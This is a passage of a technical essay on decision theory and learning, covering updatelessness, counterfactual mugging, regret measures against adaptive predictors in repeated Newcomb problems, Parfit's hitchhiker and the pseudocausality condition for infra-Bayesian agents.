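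The agent must also learn that deciding early is a good idea. Demski suggested that it spend the first part of its thinking time on randomly chosen smaller problems of the same kind, trying only to get the best score in each. Some of these would reward an agent for being predictable, so it could learn to decide early in such cases. It might notice the pattern too late, and its best option would then probably be to two-box.

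Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and replied by proposing the agent described earlier, which learns to one-box and to avoid programs that take too much computation for the predictor to simulate. Demski's agent instead decides early and then thinks for as long as it likes. The reward comes in the same round, so an agent that has learned Kosoy's policy will one-box however steeply it discounts, even in a last round. Demski had already agreed that learning theory handles a perfect predictor well regardless of discounting.

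They still differ over what the agent learns from. Kosoy's agent needs enough actual rounds to discover the rule. Demski wants an agent to learn much of what it needs by thinking. He points out that someone who knows the rules of chess can improve by working through imagined games, so the limit is thinking time, not the number of real opponents. Kosoy objects that the agent needs experience to find out the rules. To study agents that read each other's code, she would have learning agents play many single games, each against a new partner, and let them learn how to use the code they see.

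She has also sketched how thinking could reduce the number of rounds an agent needs to learn. An agent might have good evidence that a certain program describes its environment, but the program may be too slow to consult before acting. In its spare time, the agent could discover that a faster program gives the same answers and use that one instead. Otherwise, it might need a very large number of rounds to learn from experience that the faster program is useful.

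Kosoy and Demski both accept that some predictors are too weak to matter. Kosoy joked about a "predictor" that is one line of code that always defects, with a comment saying it defects only because it knows the other player will. An agent gains nothing by cooperating with this program. Demski was willing to stop requiring a good theory to handle the purely logical versions of the problem.

### How long to think before choosing a policy

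Demski's earlier post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, describes a simple procedure for deciding early. An agent with time *n* to think runs a logical inductor for a much shorter time, *f*(*n*), and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for the full time *n*, and the policy determines how it acts on the improved beliefs.

The procedure works in the "agent simulates predictor" problem if the predictor has enough time to simulate the agent's choice of policy. The agent chooses its policy before it can work out the forecast, so it still treats the forecast as depending on that policy. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to its confidence that the agent will one-box, the agent always one-boxes. If the predictor fills the box whenever this confidence is at least 95%, the agent one-boxes with probability just above 95%. The box is then always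 full, and in almost 5% of rounds the agent also takes the extra 1, so it averages about 10.05.

The same method handles *logical counterfactual mugging*. In the version from *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of the coin. The agent chooses to pay if it cannot compute the digit within time *f*(*n*), because both outcomes still look possible at that point.

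A slower-growing *f* covers digits that are easier to compute, but it also leaves the agent with poor policies for longer. Suppose it takes 20 steps of thought to find a sensible policy. With *f*(*n*) = √*n*, the agent finds one when it has 400 steps in total. With *f*(*n*) = log₂ *n*, it needs more than a million steps. Until then, the agent chooses its policy using beliefs so crude that it may take absurd possibilities seriously. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how to choose *f*. It also fails on Troll Bridge however slowly *f* grows. *Doubts about Updatelessness* reports growing doubt that anyone can achieve more than this partial form of updatelessness.

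The foolish early commitments that Demski feared are a similar problem. Kosoy thought the agent might be able to choose when its commitments expire, and Demski listed some ways to do this. The agent could set a limit, or set a date by which it will set one. It could also count down through the ordinals, which extend the whole numbers beyond the finite ones but still guarantee that every countdown ends. Demski thought expiry would usually work, except in *commitment races*, where each party gains by committing before the others. Vladimir Nesov said in the same discussion that an agent trying to commit before everyone else ends up throwing away all its knowledge.

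*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* applies the worry about early commitment to artificial agents. It describes updatelessness as accepting a loss in this universe for a benefit in one that doesn't exist, and recommends building agents that keep updating at least until they know more than their makers.

### Paying forever on one coin toss

Demski's clearest example of the conflict between updatelessness and learning is a counterfactual mugging that never ends. The predictor tosses a coin once, and it lands heads. Every week, the predictor asks the agent for $100 because of that toss. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads.

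Before the toss, a policy of always paying was worth an average of $4,950 a week. An updateless agent never revises this figure, so it pays forever. After a hundred weeks it has lost $10,000, and it will never receive anything. If the predictor tossed a new coin every week, the same policy would have earned the agent about $495,000 by then.

Some readers of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* saw nothing wrong with paying forever, and one compared the case to a single mugging with a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example persuades mainly people who already share his intuition, and he thinks another of his examples there makes the point better. Suppose the agent's prior gives some probability to living in Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings everywhere else. If this probability is 50%, an updateless agent on Earth refuses an ordinary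 mugging whenever the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950. If it is 1%, the reward must be worth more than about $490,000. This holds even though the agent has long known that it lives on Earth. An agent that updated on this knowledge would have stopped caring about the lizards.

This matters for learning because an agent that starts out ignorant needs a broad prior, which includes many strange worlds. A reader objected that the lizards would matter only if they outweighed equally strange beings with the opposite taste. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem. He still expects that such an agent's actions will often depend more on other possible worlds than on what it knows about its own, unless someone designs the prior to prevent this.

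He therefore considers a requirement he calls *Eventual Learning*. At time *t*, the agent follows UDT using its prior updated on everything up to time *f*(*t*), which may lag behind *t* but must grow without limit. For example, an agent might update on everything except the last ten weeks. With the reused coin, it would pay for ten weeks, lose $1,000 and then refuse. If the coin were new each week, it would always pay, because it would always choose before updating on the latest toss. The requirement does not fix the length of the delay, and an agent with no delay would satisfy it without being updateless at all. Demski does not insist that every rational agent meet it.

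Kosoy has proposed a criterion for learning about mathematics that makes a similar distinction. She says an agent that satisfies it will pay in repeated logical counterfactual mugging when each round uses a new digit, but will refuse when the predictor reuses one digit forever. The agent will also pay if the digit changes only every *k* rounds. Roughly, the criterion requires the agent's average regret to shrink as it gets more time to compute. If the agent has computed a reused digit and found that it lost, continuing to pay would add $100 of regret in every later round. With new digits, it wins about half the rounds, so it does better by paying. Kosoy leaves open exactly what counts as a new digit, and for which problems her agents end up with the best updateless policy.

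She thinks an agent should learn about mathematics but stick to its prior about the physical world. The agent can safely repeat a computation that has no side effects, but a physical experiment may do lasting harm. This seems to imply that the agent should keep paying on a physical coin, even a reused one. One of Demski's readers shared both intuitions and would pay every time for the coin but probably never for the digit of pi.

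A standard argument against updating is that an agent that updates will want to change itself into one that doesn't. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an example in which an agent must write a program that will face logical counterfactual mugging. The agent cannot compute the digit, but the program will be able to. On the usual payoffs, the agent wants the program to pay whatever the digit turns out to be, so the program must pay even when it can prove that the world in which it would be rewarded is impossible.

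Demski accepts that an agent which fully trusts its prior should reason this way, but he thinks a broad prior does not deserve that trust. In 2024, he also knew of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would want to stay updateless. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results about when agents preserve their own properties, including for several versions of UDT. Such results depend on their assumptions, and one reader had already pointed out that an agent's later decisions may correlate with different facts than its earlier decisions do, which could give the earlier agent a reason to build a different kind of successor.

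The agent may be able to compromise by paying only some of the time. Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested treating the agent's policy as a bargain between its hypotheses. The agent might accept a loss of $100 once under one hypothesis to gain $10,000 under another, but it would not accept such losses forever. Demski notes that this is hard to apply to a single mugging, because the branch that pays gets nothing in return, so the payment would have to be part of a larger bargain. Another reader replied that the dilemma remains for each payment, because the agent either acts on what it has learned or keeps to its earlier plan. Demski saw no conflict between this and his suggestion, which was about how to divide a long series of payments.

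### An agent that has learned nothing

Philosophers usually present counterfactual mugging as a single event. Demski thinks we should first ask how the agent came to believe it was in that situation. If an agent faces only one round and has learned nothing beforehand, he says, it can reasonably do anything, including refuse to pay. Nothing has yet corrected its prior, and it may still be learning how to reason.

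This does not make every single-round problem arbitrary. Demski accepts that an agent can learn enough about the world to recognise a counterfactual mugging the first time it meets one, for example by watching others go through it or hearing about it from someone reliable. He thinks this agent should pay, because paying is the better policy on average.

Another participant in that discussion found the argument circular because the average includes the branch where the coin landed the other way, and whether that branch should still count is the point in dispute. Demski replied that decision theory is meant to guide future choices. People working out how to respond to such muggings have not yet seen the coin, so both branches are still open to them and paying is the better plan. His reply gives a good reason to adopt the policy in advance, but it is less convincing for an agent that first considered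 the problem when the predictor asked for the money, which was the case the other participant cared about.

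## What a learner should be compared with

An agent that two-boxes in every round against a perfect predictor earns 1 per round. With the contents of the boxes already fixed, it could not have earned more by one-boxing, because the box it would have taken was empty. But an agent that one-boxed from the start would have earned 10 per round. Both comparisons are correct, so the claim that an agent learns to act optimally means little unless we know which comparison it uses.

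### Two kinds of regret

Let *a*ₜ be the agent's action in round *t*, *f*ₜ the forecast and *u*(*a*, *f*) the payoff. Over *T* rounds,

external regret = max over actions *a* of Σ *u*(*a*, *f*ₜ) − Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *f*ₜ)

policy regret = max over policies π of Σ *u*(*a*ₜ(π), *f*ₜ(π)) − Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *f*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ(π) and *f*ₜ(π) are the action and the forecast that would have occurred if the agent had followed π from the first round. Against a perfect predictor, the figures per round are:

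| Agent's policy | Earnings | Best action with the same forecasts | External regret | Best policy with its own forecasts | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 10 | 11 (two-boxing) | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Always two-box | 1 | 1 (two-boxing) | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Suppose the agent one-boxes in *N* of the *T* rounds. Each time, it leaves 1 behind in the transparent box, so its external regret is *N*. In each of the remaining rounds, it two-boxes and earns 1 instead of 10, so its policy regret is 9(*T* − *N*). No learner can keep both low, because external regret per round can shrink to zero only if one-boxing becomes rare, and policy regret per round then approaches 9.

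External regret repeats the dominance argument for two-boxing, which is also why two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy against a policy-reading predictor.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that external regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent reacts to the player. External regret compares the player's actions with different ones, but assumes the opponent would still have reacted to the originals. Arora et al. add that an algorithm can achieve low external regret by making the alternatives look bad. For example, if a predictor copies the agent's last choice, an agent that always two-boxes keeps the next box empty, so one-boxing would earn it nothing.

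Their own formula for external regret keeps the player's past actions fixed and changes only the present one. An action-reading predictor would change its forecast to match, so by this formula always two-boxing against it has a regret of 9 a round, and the two kinds of regret agree. They conflict again with the copying predictor, because its forecast depends only on past actions.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) states the conflict as a general theorem: against some opponents with a short memory, low regret of either kind means high regret of the other. In the paper's example, if a player's previous two actions were identical, it gets 1/2 for repeating the action and 1 for switching. If they differed, it gets 0. A player that never switches earns 1/2 a round and has an external regret of 1/2. But the example doesn't prove the theorem, because a player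 that switches every second round earns 1 and 0 in turn, which also averages 1/2, and has no regret of either kind. The copying predictor is enough to prove the theorem, because a player's regrets against it are again *N* and 9(*T* − *N*), to within 10 over the whole game.

Arora and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears when both players use algorithms that have low external regret and respond only slightly to the other's last few actions. This result does not cover the copying predictor, which reverses its forecast after a single action. The result also measures regret by counting only the opponent's reaction to those last few actions. If a predictor forecasts from the agent's entire record, a few one-boxing choices late in the game barely change its forecast. An agent that always two-boxes then has no regret by this measure, although one-boxing from the start would have earned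 ten times as much.

### Predictors with a limited memory

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every predictor. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that for any player, there is an opponent against which policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The opponent in their proof looks only at the player's first action. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to make its first choice, and the predictor leaves the box empty forever if the agent one-boxes and fills it forever otherwise. Always two-boxing would earn 11 a round. The agent has a one in two chance of a permanently empty box, so it earns at most 6 a round on average. If it two-boxes from the second round on, its external regret is close to zero, since nothing it does then affects the forecasts.

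The result changes if the predictor remembers only the last *m* actions. The agent can then divide the game into batches longer than *m* rounds and take the same action throughout each batch. An ordinary learning algorithm treats each batch as one round, with the batch's average payoff as its payoff. With the copying predictor and batches of 50, only the first prediction in each batch depends on the previous batch. A one-boxing batch therefore averages 9.8 or 10, and a two-boxing batch averages 1 or 1.2, so even an algorithm that only compares immediate payoffs will learn to one-box.

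Batching slows learning. If the original algorithm's regret grows with √*T*, the policy regret of the batched version grows with *T*^(2/3). To reduce its average shortfall to a tenth, the agent must then play a thousand times as many rounds, rather than a hundred times as many. According to Arora and colleagues, later work showed that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general when players see only the payoffs of their own actions.

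Batches can also help against a policy-reading predictor if it can see which action the agent has drawn for the current batch. The agent's choice is certain from the second round of the batch, so the box is full for the rest of a one-boxing batch. If the predictor knows only the probability of drawing each action, two-boxing batches still look better by 1, and the agent has to keep a probability fixed during each batch instead of an action. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines policy regret for opponents that respond to the learner's last *m* policies. Once the learner has repeated a policy *m* times, the response stays the same. The definition compares the learner with the best fixed policy, with each policy judged against the response it would produce.

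It also matters which policies the learner is compared with. In their main results, Arora, Dekel and Tewari compare it with constant actions. Suppose a predictor fills the box if at least five of the learner's last ten choices were to one-box. Always one-boxing earns 10 a round, but alternating between one-boxing and two-boxing keeps the box full and earns an average of 10.5. A learner that always one-boxes therefore has no regret against constant actions, even though it could earn more by alternating.

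*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) compares the player with strategies that respond to the history of play and may change over time. One example is tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. Two such players each earn 0.6 a round, compared with 0.2 for mutual defection. Tit-for-tat has high external regret, because defecting against a cooperating partner always looks better, but it has low regret by the paper's new measure. Liu and colleagues prove that low regret by this measure is possible only with limits on the opponent's memory and on the memory and variability of the comparison strategies.

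### Predictors that forgive

A limited memory guarantees that the predictor eventually forgets the agent's mistakes. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, ask more generally how quickly an agent must be able to recover. They imagine a person A who makes *k* choices, possibly all bad, and then discovers how the environment works. Person B has acted optimally from the start. An environment is *value-stable* if, after every possible history of *k* rounds, A has a policy for which

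P(B's reward − A's reward over the next *n* rounds > *d*(*k*) + *n*ε) ≤ φ(*n*)

for every positive ε. The allowance *d*(*k*) must grow more slowly than *k*, and the probabilities φ(*n*) must add up to a finite number. Both may depend on ε, but neither may depend on what happened in the first *k* rounds. Roughly, A almost catches up with B, and the cost of past mistakes becomes negligible compared with the time A spent making them.

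Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every one of them. Their agent acts on one hypothesis about the environment and occasionally tries another under which a higher average is possible. If the agent doesn't get that higher average, it drops the new hypothesis or returns to it later with a stricter test. Because the agent can recover quickly, it loses little total reward to these trials.

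A predictor that copies A's last choice is value-stable. No matter how often A has two-boxed before, it loses at most 10 in the first round in which it one-boxes, and every later box is full as long as it keeps one-boxing. If the predictor instead fills the box in proportion to A's one-boxing rate over the last ten rounds, A loses at most 55 in total while its record improves.

An environment can let A recover from its mistakes and still not be value-stable, because recovery may take too long. Suppose two-boxing in round *k* makes the predictor leave the box empty for the next *k* rounds. After 10,000 rounds, A may have to wait another 10,000 for a full box, so its loss grows in proportion to *k*. If the box stays empty for only √*k* rounds, A waits at most 100, and the environment is value-stable. Ryabko and Hutter call the slower kind of environment *recoverable*. For any countable class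 of recoverable environments, some policy's average gets arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often, but it may drop in between.

They also give an example of why a learner can fail when recovery is slow. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 0, but in some environments it starts to give 2 once the agent has taken it for longer without a break than it has ever taken the first action. To rule this out, the agent would have to spend about half its life on an action that may never give any reward. No policy does best in every environment of this class.

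The unforgiving predictor, which never fills the box again after a single two-boxing choice, is not even recoverable, because A falls at least 9 further behind B in every round. If this were the only predictor an agent could meet, always one-boxing would still be optimal, so value-stability is sufficient but not necessary. The difficulty arises when the class also contains a predictor that always fills the box, because the agent can't tell the two apart while it one-boxes. If it never two-boxes, it gives up 1 a round against the predictor that always fills the box, but if it ever does, it loses 9 a round against the unforgiving one. For unforgiving environments, Ryabko and Hutter prove a weaker guarantee, based on the average that an agent can still reach after the worst possible history, which is 1 a round with the unforgiving predictor.

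In their framework, the environment's response depends on past events and the current action, so the framework covers action-reading and history-learning predictors. It covers a policy-reading predictor only if we treat the choice of a policy as the action.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, define a good learner without asking what any untaken action would have paid. Their agent makes a choice in each round and estimates what it will earn. A hypothesis also consists of a recommended choice and an estimate, which they call its promise. The agent has to meet two requirements:

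- *No overestimation.* In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its earnings on average.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. In those tests, the earnings must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

With a perfect action-reading predictor, the promise in the hypothesis "one-box and expect 10" holds in every test, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis. From some round on, the agent's own estimates must therefore be at least 10. Because the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must earn 10 on average, which it can do only by one-boxing in nearly every round. If the predictor makes random errors in 10% of rounds, the same reasoning applies to promises just below 9.

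Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the payoff it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder determines the action, pays its bid and receives the payoff. A small regular allowance gives each hypothesis further chances after it has failed. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no agent can meet the requirements with only as much time as its hypotheses have.

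The conclusion that auction agents learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem is right for a predictor that reads the agent's action, but not for one that copies its last choice. The agent is designed to be myopic and considers only the current round's reward, like an agent with a discount factor of zero. A hypothesis can recommend two-boxing and promise a reward of 11 after a one-boxing round and 1 after a two-boxing round. This promise always holds, and the agent can match it on average only by two-boxing almost always, which earns it about 1 a round. Against a predictor that reads its policy, the agent one-boxes if its choices are deterministic, because a predictor that knows its probabilities then knows its actions.

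Oesterheld and colleagues reject regret as a test of rationality. In one of their problems, an agent chooses between a sure payoff of 1/2 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the sure payoff in this problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that takes the 1/2, as theirs learns to do, has a regret of 1/2 every time. But it could not have obtained the 1, because the other option would have paid 0 if its program had chosen it.

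An agent that can randomize unpredictably can lower its external regret, but this may reduce its income. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent one-boxes with probability *p*. One-boxing is worth 1/4 + *p*/2, and two-boxing is worth *p*/4 more. The agent's average income rises from 0.25 when *p* is 0 to 0.75 when *p* is 1. Its external regret is *p*²/4, which rises from 0 to 0.25, so the agent with the lowest regret also has the lowest income. This is a convincing objection to judging a learner by external regret, but it does not apply to policy regret, which is zero when *p* is 1.

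Their own standard allows many outcomes when two agents that meet it play each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agents can learn to cooperate even though neither considers later rounds. But they can also converge to almost any other pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee alone.

### Fairness

For some predictors, no standard of comparison seems reasonable. If a predictor fills the box only for programs written in a certain language, all other programs will find it empty whatever they choose. In response to the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, Yudkowsky proposed that a decision problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent decides and not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because all agents that one-box are treated the same way.

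Kosoy applies the principle to learning. Agents often need to randomize to learn efficiently, and a predictor might respond badly to even a small probability of two-boxing. In her criterion for learning about mathematics, she therefore evaluates an agent as if it had followed the most favourable nearby policy, and adds a penalty equal to the distance between that policy and the agent's actual one. She reasons that an agent should be judged more on its decisions than on the exact probabilities it gives them. For the same reason, she ignores the side effects of the agent's computations. She suspects, but has not proved, that if the predictor's response changes at a limited rate as the agent's probabilities change, such agents converge to the policy that functional decision theory recommends.

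An obvious objection is that this rules out failures by definition. Suppose a predictor fills the box only if the agent is at least 99.9% likely to one-box. An agent that one-boxes 99% of the time always finds the box empty and earns 0.01 a round on average, while a constant one-boxer earns 10. Their probabilities of one-boxing differ by only 0.01, so with payoffs between 0 and 11, the penalty is 0.11. A rule like Kosoy's would credit the agent with 9.89 a round, almost a thousand times what it earned.

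An agent can explore less as it learns. Once it two-boxes in fewer than one round in a thousand, this predictor fills the box, yet the rule barely distinguishes that agent from one that keeps exploring and earning nothing. This weakens a reply Kosoy could make, that a learner has to explore and should not be blamed when a predictor punishes exploration. Excusing the losses from exploration does little harm if the predictor responds gradually. When the box is full with the same probability as the agent one-boxes, an exploration rate of 1% lowers the expected payoff by only 0.09 a round. It therefore seems better to assume explicitly that the predictor responds gradually than to excuse the agent's losses whatever the predictor does.

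### Testing acts or testing decision theories

Philosophers similarly dispute what the greater wealth of one-boxers proves. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares a decision theorist to a scientist who tests treatments, and says the result depends on what the experiment varies. If it varies only the act and keeps the prediction fixed, two-boxing brings $1,000 more. If it varies the decision theory an agent uses and lets the predictor respond, agents whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get $1 million and the others $1,000. External regret makes the same comparison as the first experiment, and policy regret makes the same comparison as the second.

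Greene favours the second. He finds it odd to think of rationality as a handicap for an agent with accurate beliefs and enough ability and luck. In his view, the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, not irrationality, so a defender of two-boxing should accept that rational agents end up poorer.

His test does more than count winnings, because it checks what changes when we vary a choice or the theory that recommends it. In a medical problem he discusses, a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, but neither the choice to smoke nor a theory that recommends it changes who has the condition. Varying either one changes only whether someone gets the pleasure of smoking, so smoking is rational.

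Greene also requires that rewards not depend essentially on which decision theory the agent uses, a fairness condition he calls *theory-extensionality*. He argues that a demon killing everyone who follows causal decision theory would be no more evidence against the theory than poisoning all the treated patients in a drug trial would be evidence against the drug. His condition excuses fewer failures than Kosoy's rule. The predictor with the 99.9% threshold satisfies this condition because it responds to the agent's probability of one-boxing, not to the agent's decision theory. An agent that keeps exploring at 1% would therefore fail Greene's test.

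Greene's idealized test also assumes accurate beliefs and unlimited thinking, which removes most of what a learner has to do. He allows for a version that compares theories under limits on time and ability, which is closer to a comparison of learning algorithms. He thinks the experiment no longer tests the agent's theory if the prediction was made before the agent existed, because adopting the theory cannot influence that prediction. He suspects that no decision theory does best in every problem that meets his conditions.

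| Standard | What it favours in the repeated problem | What it assumes about the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Low external regret | Two-boxing, when the forecast does not depend on the current action | The forecasts would have been the same |
| Low policy regret | One-boxing, if the predictor rewards it | It responds only to recent actions or policies |
| Best long-run average in a value-stable class | One-boxing, if the predictor rewards it | It lets the agent recover quickly from any past choices |
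| Bounded inductive rationality | One-boxing with an action-reading predictor, two-boxing with one that copies the last choice | No general limit, but only its effect on the current round counts |
| Kosoy's allowance for small differences in probability | The best policy, with some exploration excused | It responds gradually to the agent's probabilities |
| Success-first decision theory | Using a theory that recommends one-boxing | It does not reward or punish the theory itself, and it forecasts after the agent could have adopted it |

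## When no round reveals what the predictor would do

An agent can lower its policy regret only if it can find out what payoffs other policies would bring. But in some problems, the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a situation that its own policy prevents. The agent can then play forever without showing or observing the behaviour that determines its payoff.

### A hitchhiker who never reaches town

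*Parfit's hitchhiker* is a thought experiment about a traveller stuck in the desert. A driver who is an excellent judge of people will take the traveller to town only if he expects to be paid there. The traveller has no money until they reach town, and by then they would save money by refusing to pay. In the usual story, a traveller who would refuse dies in the desert. The repeated version replaces death with a large loss.

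Suppose an agent loses 1 when it pays the fare and 10 when the driver leaves it in the desert. It pays for 50 rounds, then decides to refuse the next time it is in town, to see what happens. The driver foresees this and leaves it in the desert. The agent still plans to refuse, so the driver leaves it there in every later round too. The agent now loses 10 a round instead of 1 and never gets to try refusing. This is called *stuck exploration*.

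A simple fix is to tie each test to a particular round instead of to the next visit. The agent might use a pseudo-random rule to pick one round in a hundred and plan to refuse only then. The driver leaves the agent behind in those rounds, but each plan expires when its round ends. The tests then lower the agent's average payoff by 0.09 a round.

Even so, the agent never refuses in town. After 1,000 rounds, it has paid on all of its roughly 990 visits and spent about ten rounds in the desert. An evidential agent could notice that these were exactly the rounds when it planned to refuse, and conclude that someone was probably predicting it. This is harder for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment but treats its own choices as coming from outside them. It would notice something odd but might explain it wrongly. For example, a pseudo-random rule is a short program,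 so an environment in which the driver skips certain rounds would fit the record perfectly. An agent that believed this would see no reason to pay.

A learner that keeps one average per action can do much worse. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 0 for refusing in town and has learned that paying there costs 1. It prefers to refuse, so a driver who foresees its every action takes it to town only when it is about to pay as an experiment. It never refuses there, so nothing corrects its estimate. A driver who knew only the agent's probabilities of paying and refusing would sometimes take it to town and go unpaid, but that wouldn't help, because the agent would learn that refusing in town saves the fare.

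The agent can avoid this problem by choosing a plan before the driver makes his forecast and keeping an average payoff for each plan. Plans to pay average −1 and plans to refuse average −10. One participant in a discussion of the problem proposed a similar method, in which the agent draws its intention at random, commits to it before the round, and afterwards adjusts the probabilities without letting them reach 0 or 1. They conceded that this doesn't work when there are too many possible plans to compute. Another participant blamed the whole difficulty on a broken agent, which seems fair when there are only two plans to try.

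### Boxes the agent can see into

In *transparent Newcomb problems*, the agent can see whether the second box is full before it chooses. In one version, the predictor fills the box only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. Causal and evidential decision theorists take both boxes whatever they see, because once the contents are visible, the choice neither changes them nor provides evidence about them. These agents therefore always find the second box empty and earn 1.

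A policy now needs one choice for an empty box and one for a full box:

| If the box is empty | If the box is full | Earns against a perfect predictor | Guaranteed under the worst-case learner's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | One-box | 10 | 1 |
| One-box | Two-box | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 1 | 1 |

The last column is for an infra-Bayesian agent. Its hypothesis allows any forecast, but a departure from the forecast counts as a contradiction and so is never the worst case. Suppose the agent follows the policy in the second row, but the predictor wrongly expects it to two-box whatever it sees and so leaves the box empty. The agent sees the empty box and takes both boxes, as forecast. The forecast is wrong only about what the agent would do if it saw a full box, which never happens, so there is no contradiction and the policy guarantees only 1.

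Each of the four policies has a worst case like this, so the learner comes to expect an empty box whatever its policy. Under the hypothesis, it has a reason to two-box when the box is empty, but no reason to prefer either choice when the box is full. If it settles on the policy in the last row, it earns 1 a round, which is all that the hypothesis guaranteed. It has no regret by its own standard, although the policy in the second row would have earned ten times as much.

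The learner does better if the predictor instead responds to what the agent would do on seeing an *empty* box, and leaves the box empty only if it expects two-boxing there. The best policy is then to one-box on an empty box and two-box on a full one, which earns 11 every time. The agent's income still depends on what it would do with an empty box, which it never sees if the forecasts are right. Kosoy told AXRP that this version causes no trouble, because a predictor that wrongly expected two-boxing would have to show the agent an empty box, and the agent would refute the forecast by one-boxing.

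### Pseudocausality

The condition that separates these two versions is *pseudocausality*. Call the observations and actions of one round a course of events. For a policy π, let *S*(π) be the set of courses of events that have positive probability when the agent follows π and the predictor forecasts it correctly. Let *C*(π) be the set of all courses of events in which the agent acts as π prescribes, whatever it observes. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

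if *S*(π) ⊆ *C*(π*), then π is also optimal.

In other words, an agent with a worse policy must have some chance of actually doing something that π* would not do.

The version that depends on full boxes has two optimal policies, shown in the first two rows of the table. If π* is the first, the third policy is a counterexample. An agent following it always finds an empty box and one-boxes, as π* would, but earns 0 instead of 10. If π* is the second, the fourth policy is a counterexample, because an agent following it always finds an empty box and two-boxes, as π* would, but earns less than π*. Neither optimal policy meets the condition, so this version is not pseudocausal.

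Parfit's hitchhiker fails too. An agent that would refuse to pay spends every round in the desert, where it has nothing to decide, so it never does anything that a paying agent would not do.

Another way to compare the problems is to ask what happens if an agent follows the best policy but the predictor expects the opposite:

| Problem | Best policy | Wrong forecast | Chance of refuting it in one round |
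|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | Two-boxing | 100% |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Payment | 99% |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay on heads | Refusal | 50% |
| Transparent boxes, empty box matters | One-box if empty | Two-boxing if empty | 100% |
| Transparent boxes, full box matters | One-box if full | Two-boxing if full | 0% |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay | Refusal | 0% |

The theorem in Gelb's series covers pseudocausal problems that repeat forever. The agent discounts losses by a factor γ, giving the loss in round *k*, counting from 0, weight (1 − γ)γ^*k*. As γ approaches 1, the lowest loss that the agent can guarantee under its hypothesis approaches the lowest loss possible against a perfect predictor. By the same theorem, if an agent's policies approach the best guarantee as γ approaches 1, their actual losses approach the lowest possible.

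The first half of the proof is that a policy can't guarantee more than it actually achieves, because the correct forecast is always among those the hypothesis allows. For the other half, suppose the agent follows π* in every round. Pseudocausality ensures that any forecast that makes π* do worse than it should also has some chance of ending in a contradiction. The calculation drops the probability of that contradiction, so at most a fraction α of the probability survives each such round, where α is below 1 and is the same for every round. After *m* such rounds, at most α^*m* is left. If *m* is small, the bad rounds barely affect a patient agent's overall result, and if *m* is large, the case has almost no weight.

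Kosoy made a broader claim to AXRP, saying that an infra-Bayesian agent will always converge to the payoff of the best updateless policy if it has the right hypothesis in its prior and repeatedly plays a finite pseudocausal problem. Convergence also requires an algorithm that learns the hypothesis with low regret, and the theorem does not provide one.

### How a predictor's mistakes help

Suppose the predictor in the full-box version always fills the box for agents that would one-box on seeing it full, but also mistakenly fills it with probability ε for agents that would two-box. The problem is now pseudocausal as long as ε is below 0.9, because agents that would two-box on seeing a full box sometimes see one.

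This doesn't affect the choice if the agent plays only one round. With ε at 0.01, the worst forecast for an agent that two-boxes on an empty box is that it would also two-box on a full one. If it would in fact one-box on a full box, it gets 1 with probability 0.99 and reaches a contradiction with probability 0.01. A contradiction counts as the best payoff, 11, so the policy guarantees 1.1. An agent that would two-box on a full box gets 11 with the same 0.01 probability, so its policy also guarantees 1.1.

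Over many rounds, the two policies come apart. Define the loss in a round as the amount by which the payoff falls short of 11. Suppose the agent two-boxes on an empty box and one-boxes on a full one for *n* rounds, and the predictor wrongly expects two-boxing on a full box in *k* of them. Each wrong forecast goes unrefuted with probability 1 − ε, so all *k* go unrefuted with probability (1 − ε)^*k*. The agent then loses 10 in each of those *k* rounds and 1 in each of the others. A contradiction in any round removes the whole course of events from the calculation, so the mean loss is

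(1 − ε)^*k* × (10*k* + (*n* − *k*)) / *n*.

Gelb's series gives only the two ends of this range. If the forecast is wrong every time, the loss shrinks in proportion to (1 − ε)^*n*. If it is right in most rounds, the loss approaches its ordinary level, which is 1 here. The formula agrees with both results and also shows which number of wrong forecasts is worst.

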